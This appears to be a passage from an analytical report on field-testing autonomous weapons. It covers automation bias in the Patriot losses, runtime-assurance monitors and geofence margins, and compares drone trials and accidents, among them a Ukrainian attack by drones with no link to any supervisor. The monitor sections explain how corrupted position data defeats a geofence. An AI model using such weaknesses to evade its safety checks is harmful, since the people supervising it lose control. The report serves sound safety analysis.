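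Hawley (2008), in *Avoiding Friendly Fire Incidents Through Performance Assessment*, calls the 18% rate of fratricide, meaning attacks on one's own side, unacceptable. The rate is alarming, but it comes from only 11 engagements. If those were independent, the underlying rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 2% to 52%. How the crews made their mistakes is better evidence than the percentage.

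According to *Not by Widgets Alone* in Armed Forces Journal, the Army's chief of air defence artillery, Major General Michael Vane, asked the laboratory in early 2004 to look into what he called a "lack of vigilance" among Patriot crews. In an email that Hawley quotes, Vane described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

Besides boredom, an order with an unintended effect contributed to the loss of the F-18. After the Tornado incident, commanders had left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that someone could check again before anything fired. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screen. The tactical director, an officer at the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode, so the first available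 launcher fired. The missile flew toward the false target, and its seeker locked on to the F-18.

Someone's quick reaction to something they had noticed caused the accident. The crews believed the display because the Army had taught them to, and the director either did not know or forgot what his order would do. An Army board recommended reprimanding him because, it found, he had enough information to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thinks this finding reflects hindsight bias. His view is more persuasive, given how short a missile's flight is and how thoroughly the crews had learned to trust the system. The standby rule was probably meant to add human control, but under it one ambiguously worded order could fire a weapon.

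People who rely on automated decisions can become less attentive to information that contradicts them, which psychologists call automation bias. Hawley attributes the 2003 losses to this bias combined with short training, rote drills and personnel rules that moved crews on before they became proficient. He concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is, in practice, fully automated. He has a stake in this explanation, because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. But the paper also makes him more credible, because he wrote it before the accidents, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him he had predicted everything that happened.

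Ding (2024) puts more of the blame on procurement. He examines four cases, including the 2003 Patriot losses and the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the USS *Vincennes* in 1988. He accepts that human error played a part, but argues that the way senior officials and contractors developed the software was central to the risk of accidents. The two explanations are compatible, since designing an automatic mode with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement leaves a badly trained crew even less able to correct the machine. But for a trial team, Hawley's account suggests testing with ordinary crews, and Ding's suggests having those crews try the software while the contractor can still change it.

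The Army responded by changing the chain of decisions before a launch, adding incidents like those of 2003 to its training and accepting that the system could be wrong. Hawley reports that similar mistakes still happened in operational tests of Patriot software upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script and crews faced something they had not trained for. A trial that follows its script closely may therefore miss the most important errors.

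### Evidence beyond Patriot

Experiments show related effects, usually in calmer conditions. A test of a simple decision aid for redirecting Tomahawk missiles showed a potential for automation bias, and more automation did not necessarily improve the controllers' performance. In a study of Tomahawk strike planning, people used the automation significantly more often under time pressure but did not significantly change how they solved the problem. In another laboratory experiment, all three automated aids improved performance and reduced workload compared with manual control, but people who had used the most automated aid had trouble returning to manual control. A follow-up experiment found that an aid's failures affected its users more than a long period of reliable operation. That finding supports training operators with deliberate faults, because experiencing one convincing failure may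 influence them more than a warning in a briefing.

Research on armed forces themselves is scarcer. Resnick Samotin (2026), of the US Military Academy, notes that evidence on how they use AI is limited, and uses a survey experiment to test theories about how prone they are to automation bias. The study also discusses algorithm aversion, the opposite problem, in which people are too quick to distrust automated advice. Surveys can compare how much people trust a recommendation, which is relevant to training, but respondents have not just worked a dull shift and are not watching a drone approach a boundary, so trial teams will still have to test their own operators.

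Distrusting the system can also be dangerous. Hawley argues that when many ballistic missiles arrive at once, operators who supervise too closely may be overwhelmed or may not give the system the freedom it needs. A test that rewards operators for every intervention would encourage them to supervise too closely. Some of the inserted events should therefore look alarming but need no action, so that the team can count unnecessary takeovers as well as missed ones.

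Human supervisors can also fail when they have enough time to act. A *Breaking Defense* article (Freedburg, 2017) groups Patriot, Tesla and Airbus accidents together as cases in which people could not switch quickly enough from monitoring to control. Scharre describes a more complicated failure in one Airbus accident, the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. When ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disengaged, and within 11 seconds the pilots had correctly identified the fault. The aircraft was still flying normally, but they then misread what it was doing and stalled it, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots had enough time but never understood the situation, partly because of poor displays and opaque automation.

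A better display is therefore as much a safety measure as a faster radio. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Puscas (2022) argues that an interface gives effective control only if it is easy to use and the operators have trained on it. She warns that dashboards that explain part of an AI system's reasoning can complicate the operator's task and weaken control. For the range drone, a coloured box around the chosen truck and a countdown to release would probably be more useful than a page of confidence scores.

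### How runtime assurance works

An automatic monitor saves time by comparing a few measurements with fixed limits instead of interpreting a scene. *Test and Evaluation of Autonomy for Air Platforms* (Livermore and Leonard, 2020), a handbook for US Air Force testers, describes runtime assurance as a layer around the tested software that detects problems and switches to a safe mode. The layer is deterministic, so it always responds to the same inputs in the same way. The handbook's diagram labels the unverified software on trial the "advanced controller" and the backup the "recovery controller".

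The timing of the switch is the difficult part. A monitor that waited until the drone crossed the boundary would be useless, because the drone cannot stop in mid-air. The tested software may keep control only while the backup could still keep the drone inside its limits. Several times a second, the system goes through these steps:

1. The monitor reads the drone's position, speed and heading.
2. It predicts where the drone could be at the next check if the tested software stays in control until then.
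3. It calculates whether the backup could still keep the drone inside the limits from there, allowing for delay and measurement error.
4. If the backup could, the tested software keeps control until the next check.
5. If the backup could not, it takes over immediately, while it still has room to manoeuvre.

The drone always stays in positions from which the backup can recover, provided it starts in one and the monitor's measurements and predictions are right. This holds however badly the tested software behaves between checks, as long as the prediction in the second step covers the worst the software could do in that time.

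The calculation involves only the aircraft and the backup, so engineers do not have to understand how the tested software makes decisions. This is valuable when the software contains a neural network. The backup can also be very simple, and a program that only turns away and circles is much easier to check than one that searches for trucks.

Besides turning away, possible responses range from an alert to a recovery manoeuvre or a safe shutdown, according to the Department of Defense guidebook for developmental testers, and a good recovery lets the team restart the software and continue the test. Livermore and Leonard add that a team can run several monitors one after another or provide more than one backup. They also argue that testers can be more aggressive when they trust the monitor, which helps because finding where software fails is sometimes the quickest way to learn where it works.

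### A geofence with numbers

Suppose the range drone's backup responds to the boundary with a level turn. The radius of the turn is the speed squared, divided by gravity times the tangent of the bank angle:

R = v² / (g × tan φ)

At 25 metres a second and 45 degrees of bank, where the tangent is 1, the turn radius is 625 divided by 9.81, or about 64 metres. A drone flying straight at the boundary gets that much closer to it while turning to fly parallel. If the monitor takes half a second to detect the problem and the drone takes another second to bank, the drone also travels about 38 metres towards the boundary before the turn begins.

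| Situation | Distance needed from the boundary |
|---|---|
| Straight at the boundary, still air | 101 m |
| At 30 degrees to the boundary, still air | 27 m |
| Straight at the boundary, 10 m/s tailwind | 161 m |
| Straight at the boundary, a person commands the turn after 6.5 s | 226 m |

Any error in the measured position adds to these distances, so if the receiver may be off by ten metres, each distance must be ten metres longer. The drone must also be able to make the turn. Banking at 45 degrees in level flight raises its stalling speed by about 19%, so a slow or heavily loaded drone would need a gentler, wider turn.

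Wind makes a large difference because it pushes the drone towards the boundary during the delay and throughout the turn, and the drone has to turn past parallel to the boundary before it stops getting closer. If a team set the fence at 110 metres on a calm morning, with a small allowance for error, the drone would cross the boundary on a windy afternoon.

Using one fixed distance for every approach would be simple, but it would stop the drone 161 metres from the boundary even when the drone was flying almost parallel to it. The testers would then learn less about how the software behaves near the boundary. A monitor that takes heading and wind into account can let the drone fly much closer, but the team has more to check in such a monitor.

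Testers should also practise with the fence where a late turn would do no harm, such as by first drawing it across the middle of the range. Livermore and Leonard describe a similar approach to collision avoidance, in which a real aircraft flies towards a simulated one that exists only in the data the real aircraft's software receives. The team would want to test the fence in a strong tailwind and with the satellite signal deliberately cut.

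### What a monitor cannot judge

Checking a single fence takes only a short calculation. If the drone must also avoid three other drones and a closed road, stay above a minimum height and manage limited fuel, the backup may have to choose between hazards, since turning away from the fence could cause a collision with another drone. Livermore and Leonard say that working out a safety boundary with many dimensions and checking it in real time is a significant challenge, and that the line between safe and unsafe is often blurry. The Department of Defense guidebook lists the same difficulty, along with the extra computing load and the need to verify the monitor itself.

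A certified monitor can guarantee that an aircraft running unknown software stays within flight-safety limits, but only limits that someone wrote down, and only if the monitor's data are correct. Elsewhere, the Air Force handbook describes such a monitor more confidently, as a perfect balance between letting the software run and guaranteeing that the aircraft stays within certain limits. That description is fair for the limits the monitor covers.

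Bad data can defeat a monitor that works as designed. If interference shifted the drone's reported position 300 metres towards the centre of the range, the monitor would begin the turn 300 metres late, and the drone would end up 300 metres outside the boundary while the log showed it just inside. Livermore and Leonard count runtime assurance as a defence against jamming and false signals, but it works as one only if the monitor has data that the attacker has not corrupted. Independent radar or a camera that recognises landmarks would help, but a second copy of the same receiver would probably be wrong in the same way.

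But if a monitor's false alarms interrupt harmless flights, its designers will be tempted to make it wait before acting, as Uber did with its one-second delay. The range drone flies 25 metres during each second of delay. Livermore and Leonard also caution that unexpected behaviour by autonomous software is not necessarily wrong, so a monitor that treated all unexpected behaviour as a fault would stop the drone from showing the abilities the army wants to test.

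A geofence also cannot distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones. If a maintenance crew drives its own truck into the range drone's target area, the release device will allow the drone to attack it, because the location is permitted. The team could permit releases only within 20 metres of each scrapped truck, which would protect the crew for most of its journey but not when it parked beside one. In war, planners could not rely on such small zones, because the enemy's trucks would move.

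Engineers could write a monitor to check the target as well, but it would have to recognise trucks, people and perhaps signs of surrender. That would make it roughly as complicated as the software it was checking, and it would lose the simplicity that makes a geofence trustworthy. It could also make the same mistakes as that software, particularly if both were trained on the same images.

### Pilots, cut-offs and monitors compared

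The Air Force has tested autonomous flight software on crewed aircraft. Livermore and Leonard mention a Learjet and a modified F-16, both with automatic protection that prevents the software from causing a loss of control. The crew can respond to things nobody anticipated, while the protection reacts to dangerous manoeuvres faster than a pilot could.

The comparison below is a judgement about typical arrangements. It assumes an alert pilot, a remote operator with a camera feed and a separate cut-off radio, and an onboard monitor that checks position and flight limits.

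| Failure | Pilot on board | Remote cut-off | Automatic monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft heads for the boundary | Likely to catch it | Likely, if the operator is watching | Very likely, and soonest |
| Tested software makes a violent manoeuvre | May be too late | Probably too late | Likely, if the limits cover it |
| Cut-off radio fails | Unaffected | Cannot act, unless loss of signal triggers the cut-off | Unaffected |
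| Reported position is wrong | May see it from the window | May see it on separate radar | Misses it if it uses the same data |
| Software chooses the wrong truck | Possible, with a clear view and enough time | Possible, with a good picture and enough time | Misses it inside the permitted area |
| A walker appears on the range | Possible | Possible, if the camera points the right way | Misses it without a suitable sensor |

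A pilot on board catches the widest range of failures, but this puts a life at risk and means testing a different aircraft from the one the army will use. A remote cut-off can be fitted to the drone itself, but it adds link delay and usually offers only one crude response, which would be dangerous over a crowd. An automatic monitor works all day without lapses and is the only one of the three likely to stop a violent manoeuvre in time. If the drone chooses the wrong truck, the crew still depends on a person noticing early enough.

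Using all three closes some of these gaps but raises the problem of which has priority. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the design philosophies of Airbus and Boeing. It finds that each has its own risks and that either one needs clear communication and consistent application. It also finds that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

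The range drone's safety operator should probably be able to bring the aircraft down whatever the monitor is doing, because a monitor that has the drone's position wrong could steer it out of the range. The operator should not be able to switch off the geofence during a flight. An operator who misread the map could then still end a good run by mistake, but could not send the drone over the boundary.

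## Trials and accidents compared by who was supervising

Companies and reporters usually say whether a human approved a strike, but less often say who else could have stopped the machine, whether anyone did, or how many attempts came before the one they describe. The trials below are ordered from most supervision to least. The position of Scout AI's demonstration is uncertain because little is public about the people who supervised it.

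### A fighter with pilots on board

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to try out flight software. From December 2022 to September 2023, the school and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, flew it 21 times with machine-learning software at the controls. By the end, the software was flying mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. It started with defensive manoeuvres and progressed to head-on passes in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour.

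The pilots in the X-62A could switch the software off, but DARPA announced in April 2024 that they never had to during the dogfights. At 1,200 miles an hour, covering 2,000 feet takes about 1.1 seconds, too little time for a person to notice and correct a mistake. In the closest passes, the crew therefore had to rely on minimum distances that the team had set beforehand and on the aircraft's automatic protection. Pilots were more useful slightly earlier, when they still had time to see a bad pass developing and break it off.

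Programmers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, or nearly 5,000 per flight on average. This was reasonable with pilots on board, because a team can fly new software much sooner when someone in the cockpit can take over. But because the software kept changing, only the last few flights are direct evidence about the final version.

Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the X-62A in May 2024. The Associated Press reported that he had seen enough to trust the software with deciding whether to launch weapons. The flights offer little support for that trust, because the software manoeuvred against an opponent agreed on in advance and never had to work out whether another aircraft was hostile.

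### Eight drones and eight pilots in Wales

On 28 April 2026, a consortium led by Applied Intuition UK, a subsidiary of an American software company, flew eight quadcopters near Usk in south-east Wales to demonstrate its swarm software to the Ministry of Defence. Two drones scouted ahead and found inflatable models of a T-90 tank, an armoured personnel carrier and a rocket launcher. After a human gave permission, the swarm carried out a simulated bombing.

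Most of this appears in RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine helps UK build hunter-killer drone swarm* (2026), which relays The Telegraph, and in *British drones target 'Russian' forces in war drills* (2026), an anonymous blog post that relays the Daily Mail. Neither mentions that every drone also had its own human pilot. Janes, a defence publisher that attended, reports this in *Applied Intuition UK progresses UAV swarming effort to boost British combat mass* (2026). Guy Hennings Haahr, the company's land systems lead, told Janes that the pilots were a safety requirement for the day and would not be there in a real operation.

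The project aims to have one operator supervise many drones. At Usk, eight drones needed eight pilots, as well as whoever approved the strike. Using eight pilots was a sensible precaution with new software and journalists nearby, but it meant the demonstration did not test whether one person can supervise a swarm. A pilot could also have corrected a drifting drone without any spectator noticing.

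The accounts differ slightly on who approved the strike. RBC-Ukraine reported that a single operator gave the swarm permission, while the blog post refers to the drones' "handlers". It would be useful to know how many decisions these people made. "A human approved the strike" would fairly describe both an operator who checked a picture of each vehicle before each attack, making three decisions, and one who released the whole swarm at once, making one decision and relying on the software for the rest.

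Both accounts also report that the company has conducted over 200 test flights, but neither breaks the figure down. If the company counts each drone's take-off separately, 200 flights could be as few as 25 outings of the full swarm. None of the three accounts gives the number of times a pilot took over, which would be more informative. Some of the evidence comes from simulation. Hennings Haahr told Janes that engineers can run thousands of simulated iterations.

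The government describes the project more modestly than the press does. RBC-Ukraine reports that the technology is being prepared for adoption by the British Army. Armed Forces Minister Al Carns told Parliament in a written answer, reported by Forces News, that the first phase ended in April 2026 and developed a "testbed", which has since been fielded to support experiments. Applied Intuition also called it a testbed when it announced the contract. "Fielded" in Carns's answer means that experimenters have the software, which would not count as fielding under the US directive.

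Britain had already flown a swarm with one operator. According to the British Army, the Military Aviation Authority issued its first categorisation for such a flight at an earlier demonstration. At the time, the Army intended to add a precision strike capability. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, argues that current "swarms" are best described as one operator running several platforms. The operator's intended role at Usk fits that description, but the safety arrangements on the day did not fit it.

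The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026) describes an experiment on Salisbury Plain in which Australian, British and US soldiers programmed drone swarms that autonomously picked out targets in woodland. Having soldiers program the drones helps a trial team because they will probably make mistakes that the developer's engineers would not.

### One operator and live warheads

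On 13 January 2026, US military personnel at Camp Blanding, Florida, used software from the company Auterion to attack three targets with three drones carrying live armour-piercing warheads. One operator controlled all the drones. According to Defense and Munitions, the operator assigned the objectives and authorised the use of lethal force, while the software navigated, kept the drones apart and guided them to their targets. Prus reports in *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test* that, according to Auterion, all three drones destroyed their targets.

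The operator authorised the attack, but the software flew the final approach. How much control the operator had depends on how late the authorisation came and whether the operator could still withdraw it. If an operator approves a strike a minute before impact and cannot abort it, and a vehicle pulls up beside the target during that minute, whether the vehicle is hit depends on the software.

The US Army divided the work similarly in Project Sandhills 2.0, an obstacle-breaching experiment at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, in August 2026. *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that soldiers operated small drones and planned their routes, and that a turret for shooting down enemy drones needed a human to authorise its weapon. Approval is harder for a defensive turret than for an attack on a parked vehicle because there is less time. At the range drone's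 speed, an enemy drone first detected 500 metres away reaches the turret in 20 seconds, which is enough time for one careful decision but perhaps not for four.

### A Swedish drone with a pilot in reserve

In January 2026, a small drone searched a snow-covered range at Karlskoga in Sweden, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable target it had found, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The drone was part of ALMA, a programme at the arms manufacturer BAE Systems Bofors to develop a cheap loitering munition, a weapon that searches an area before it attacks. Scaleout Systems, a company from Uppsala, supplied the software.

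Humans set the limits of the mission, and someone pressed a button to start it. According to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, the drone stayed connected throughout, and a pilot stood by but never intervened. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* also mentions the pilot, although according to its headline the drones require "zero external comms". These accounts are compatible because the software did not need the link to find and attack the vehicle, but the pilot would have needed it to intervene.

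A human was therefore on the loop for the whole flight. The developers want the drone to work when an enemy is jamming its radio, but the standby pilot could not intervene then. In a later demonstration for the Swedish Air Force, which Scaleout described in June 2026, the company degraded and then cut the link to one of two computers on a network. The computer continued to detect objects and sent its records when the link returned. But that computer was in a laboratory in Uppsala, according to Tom's Hardware, so the test could not show how an armed drone would behave without contact with its pilot.

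The pilot at Karlskoga seems to have had plenty of time to object. The search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission under 320, which leaves up to two minutes for the approach and the drop. That margin could shrink if the software changed targets. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes a system that ranks its targets continuously and can switch to a better one during the mission without human approval. If it loses sight of a target, it flies to the last known position and resumes the pursuit when it detects the target again. A pilot who accepted the first target might have only a few seconds to notice a switch to a second. At the speed Scaleout gives, 20 metres a second, the aircraft would fly 130 metres during a 6.5-second takeover, compared with 60 centimetres in the 30 milliseconds the software needs to process an image.

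Scaleout's article may concern a different flight. It also describes a strike demonstration at Karlskoga in the cold, but it names another company's airframe and lists the targets as a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle. Tom's Hardware treats the two as separate tests. Counting them as two successes would be unwise until someone confirms that they were separate.

The article gives more technical detail than most announcements. Scaleout reports that the drone located targets to within one or two metres and kept pursuing them when detection dropped out. It acknowledges that heavy fog challenged the detection models, but does not report how often they missed a vehicle or mistook one for another, or how many flights there were. It does not mention a standby pilot, and its claim that there was "no operator in the loop during target pursuit" would be true even if a pilot had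 been watching with a working override. The article also opens "deep in the Swedish arctic", but Karlskoga is about 800 kilometres south of the Arctic Circle.

The manufacturer, BAE Systems Bofors, did not mention the strike in its release about the three-day event, which concentrated on the roughly 20 companies that took part, TechRadar found. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* does connect the ALMA demonstration with that event. The public evidence for the strike therefore comes mainly from the software supplier, including a video it made. Nordic Defence Sector's *How the industrial giants will scale up* reports that Bofors presented ALMA in January as a concept, so the drone was at an early stage and its software will probably change a lot.

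### Scout AI's typed command

Scout AI, an American start-up, held a demonstration at a closed military site in central California. Jacobs relays Wired's account in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*. A person entered a command, and an AI model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission and passed instructions to smaller models on an off-road vehicle and several drones. The vehicle drove to a set point and released the drones, one of which blew up an unarmed truck. Jacobs reports that this happened without real-time human intervention and that the drone received "computational clearance" to detonate, which presumably means that software gave the final permission.

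How much the human had already decided depends on the wording of the command, which Jacobs does not give and a spectator could not have inferred from watching the truck explode. Under the US directive, the weapon might be semi-autonomous if the command identified one particular truck, but not if it covered any truck in the area.

The account also omits the date, the number of attempts, and whether there was a safety operator or cut-off. A military range that allows explosives would almost certainly have had someone with the authority to stop the run, and perhaps a way to disable the drones, so the demonstration may have had at least as much supervision as the Swedish flight. "Without human intervention" could mean that nobody was able to intervene, or that several people could have but chose not to.

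The chain of models complicates supervision because the planning model could misread the command, a smaller model could misread the plan, and a drone could misidentify the truck. A person who sees only the drone's camera could at best catch the last mistake. Showing someone the finished plan before the vehicle moves would be safer, because nothing is in the air yet and there is time to read it. Michael Horowitz, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania and former Pentagon official, warned that it is difficult to verify that such models behave reliably. Scout AI's technology chief, Collin Otis, said the company designed the software to work under defined rules of engagement. The company expects the system to need at least another year of development before it can be deployed.

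### Ten quadcopters with no link

In one Ukrainian test, nobody supervised the drones after they took off. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the drone manufacturer Aero Center, described the test to New Scientist, which reported it on 10 June 2026. A military unit had sent ten quadcopters towards Russian positions near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar about two years earlier. HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο*, relaying the interview, reports that the drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched on a "Terminator" mode, in which an AI model looked for targets and attacked them. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything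 will be dead."

The drones had no data link, so the unit could not monitor what they detected or call them back. Its only control was choosing where and when to send them. Someone walking at five kilometres an hour covers more than 800 metres in the ten minutes between launch and search, so a civilian or a Ukrainian soldier who was well outside the area at launch could have been inside it when the search began. UNIAN's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* relays a warning from Ars Technica about this risk of attacks on civilians and on the unit's own side.

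The unit sent piloted drones afterwards to check the results, which Kokhanovskyy summarised as a couple of soldiers and one truck. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал reports that nobody has published footage of the attack and that the conclusions came from inspecting the area later. Such an inspection can show that soldiers are dead, but it is much weaker evidence of what killed them, particularly on a front where artillery and piloted drones were also in use. It would also have been a poor way to find out whether the drones had attacked something they shouldn't have.

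Kokhanovskyy supplied the technology but, according to HuffPost Greece, did not oversee the test, so his account is second-hand. He also has a commercial interest, because he now works on systems to intercept Russian attack drones, and he told reporters he would very much like to use such systems with full autonomy. His account may still be right, but with only three targets, it doesn't explain what happened to most of the ten drones. They may have found nothing, crashed, or hit the same target twice. According to UNIAN, it is also unclear how well the drones performed compared with human pilots.

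Ukraine did not repeat the test. Its rules require a human to make the final decision to strike, and Major Danylo Polozhukhno of the 21st unmanned systems regiment told reporters that his unit does not use drones that select and attack targets by themselves. HuffPost Greece reports that the government is discussing with manufacturers whether to relax the rules. This one operation would be a poor basis for relaxing them, because the people who ran it could not observe its most important part.

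### Nine deaths at Lohatlha

In the accidents covered in this and the following sections, machines moved, fired, stopped or broke at the wrong moment. None is known to have involved software choosing the wrong target, so the accidents are better evidence about cut-offs and safe distances than about the approval of strikes.

On 12 October 2007, an Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun with two 35-millimetre barrels swung out of control during a live-fire exercise at Lohatlha, a South African army training centre. It fired along the line of neighbouring guns, killing nine soldiers and injuring about 14 others. The South African defence force's inquiry blamed a mechanical failure, but early press coverage raised the possibility of a computer fault, and people still cite the accident as a case of a robot weapon attacking its crew. The gun was already in service, so the exercise was not a field trial, although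 the same accident could happen in one.

The hardware failed first, and the layout of the exercise made the failure much worse because soldiers stood where the gun could hit them if it turned. More supervisors would probably not have helped. The gun's two barrels can fire about 1,100 rounds a minute, or 18 a second, so even an excellent safety operator would have acted only after the first shells had landed. Extra people beside the gun would also have been in danger. A strong mechanical stop to keep the barrels from turning towards the other crews, or keeping that area empty, would have protected people without anyone having to react.

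### Drone boats off California

In August 2025, Reuters reported on two accidents in US Navy tests of drone boats. In one of them, in July, a boat stalled during a test off California. While officials were trying to fix the software, a second drone boat hit it from the side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. The boats in the collision, which Reuters obtained videos of, came from competing manufacturers, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies.

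The other accident happened some weeks earlier. A crewed support boat was towing a BlackSea drone boat when the drone boat suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat. The captain went into the water and was rescued. DefenseScoop, a news site that covers military technology, first reported this accident.

A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from one unnamed source. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. L3Harris defended the safety of its product.

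More supervision of the right kind could have prevented the collision. The officials were dealing with the stalled boat, but the danger came from the moving one. A safety operator assigned only to the moving boat, with a separate radio to cut its engine, would have had a reasonable chance of stopping it. A rule that every boat stops when one fails would also have worked, and would have cost less.

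The towing accident was mostly a failure of procedure. Once the boats were tied together, someone watching with a cut-off switch would have had very little time to act before the support boat capsized. The crew needed to know that the drone boat's engine could not respond to a command, for example because someone had physically disconnected it before attaching the line. Maintenance workers isolate factory machines this way before reaching inside, and a drone boat should be isolated before it is towed, even when its software appears to be idle.

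### Anduril's tests

The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 on several failures in tests by Anduril, an American weapons company. That May, more than a dozen drone boats running Anduril's software failed during a Navy exercise off California. They rejected their instructions and stopped in the water, as they were designed to do after a fault. Sailors who took part warned in a report of safety violations and possible loss of life.

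The main failure was in the software, and the automatic response worked as designed. But a boat that stops in open water can become an obstacle for other vessels, as happened in the July collision. People watching from shore could not have moved the boats if the boats did not accept commands. A second control channel independent of the failed software would have helped, as would enough crewed boats nearby to tow the stopped boats away.

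Over the summer, a mechanical problem damaged the engine of Anduril's Fury during a ground test, before the aircraft had flown. Fury is one of the Air Force's prototype collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. The failure was unrelated to the number of people supervising the aircraft's software, but a more careful inspection might have caught the problem.

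In August, a test of Anvil, a drone that intercepts other drones, started a fire in Oregon that burned 22 acres. Whatever the cause, the fire's size suggests a weakness in range procedure, because a team that flies interceptors over dry ground in August has to expect a crash to cause a fire. A supervisor with a cut-off switch might not have prevented it, because bringing the drone down could also have started one. Cutting back the vegetation and having a fire crew ready would have been more useful.

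Anduril replied that such problems were typical of weapons development and did not point to fundamental flaws in its technology. This is a fair defence of the Fury engine, because developmental tests exist to find faults, and a company that reports none has probably not tested very hard. It is less convincing about the boats, because the sailors complained about how people ran the test as well as about the software failure, and a fast development schedule makes good safety practice more necessary.

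### The accounts side by side

"Not disclosed" in this table means that the accounts named in the last column do not include the information, though the developer or the military may well have it.

| Trial | Task given to the software | Who could intervene, and how | Runs | Takeovers | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A, United States, December 2022 to September 2023 | Fly the aircraft in mock dogfights | Pilots on board, with a switch to disable the software | 21 flights, with software changes during the series | None in the dogfights | Completed head-on passes; winner not disclosed | DARPA |
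| Eight-drone swarm, Wales, 28 April 2026 | Search, find targets, coordinate a simulated strike | One pilot per drone; an operator approved the strike | Over 200 test flights; number with eight drones not disclosed | Not disclosed | Found inflatable targets and simulated a bombing | Janes, RBC-Ukraine |
| ALMA, Sweden, January 2026 | Search, rank targets, attack | Standby pilot over a continuous link | One described; total not disclosed | None | Dropped an explosive on an engineering vehicle | TechRadar, Tom's Hardware |
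| Scout AI, California, date not disclosed | Plan the mission, drive, fly, attack | Not disclosed | One described; total not disclosed | Not disclosed | Destroyed an unarmed truck | Jacobs |
| Ten quadcopters, Ukraine, about 2024 | Search an area and attack whatever they found | Nobody after launch | One operation with ten drones | Impossible | Two soldiers and a truck, inferred afterwards; fate of most drones not disclosed | 24 Канал, HuffPost Greece |

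## What a series of successful trials proves

Most of the trials described so far succeeded. US policy relies on a version of the argument that a system that has passed its trials is safe to field. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) examines the 2012 edition of Directive 3000.09 and finds that policymakers expected verification and realistic testing to ensure that autonomous weapons would work properly. The paper distinguishes direct control, such as an operator's power to override a decision, from indirect control, which is the trust people can have in how the machine performs. A military service that stops asking an operator to approve each strike gives up some direct control and so depends more on the test results.

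The conclusion follows only if four premises are true:

1. The team did enough runs to have a good chance of seeing a failure.
2. The runs sampled the conditions that the system will meet in service.
3. The army fields the same system that the team tested.
4. The system has the same supervision in service as it had in the trials.

### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose the range drone has the same probability p of failing on every run, and one run's result has no bearing on the next. The chance of one success is 1 − p, so the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Nobody knows p, but the team can work out how high it would have to be to make a clean record unlikely. If "unlikely" means a chance of 5%, then:

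(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When n is large, this is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Clean runs | Highest failure rate the record allows |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 2,995 | 1 in 1,000 |
| About 3 million | 1 in a million |

A short series of successful trials proves little. A drone that fails one run in ten still has a 12% chance of completing 20 runs without a failure. If eight companies each built a drone with this failure rate and flew it 20 times, about one of them, on average, would have a perfect record.

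The last row matches the "Improbable" level in MIL-STD-882E. If that probability is counted per flight, the team would need about 57 years of non-stop ten-minute flights to demonstrate it. Armed forces already accept limits this low for explosives and propellants, as Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) note in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, but they use analysis to show that the limits are met because testing to that level is infeasible. The range team also used analysis to reach its "Improbable" rating for the inert flight.

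In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain that 95% confidence in the bound means that if the failure rate were above it, the chance of a clean record would be at most 5%. This is easily misread as a 95% chance that the rate is below the bound. To claim that, the team would also have to state what it believed about the failure rate before the first flight.

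The bound also depends on what the team counts. One failure in 200 runs raises it from 1.5% to about 2.35%, so a team that finds a reason to exclude one failed run, such as a gust of wind, lowers its bound considerably. If "success" means only that the drone dropped its payload and returned, 200 successes are no evidence that it chose the right truck.

Trial runs are often not independent. Suppose the team flies 20 runs on each of ten days, and something about the day, such as the angle of the sun, makes all 20 succeed or all 20 fail. The team then has ten independent results instead of 200, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1.5% to 26%. Most real series probably fall between those extremes. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that consecutive failures require more additional testing than the same number of scattered failures.

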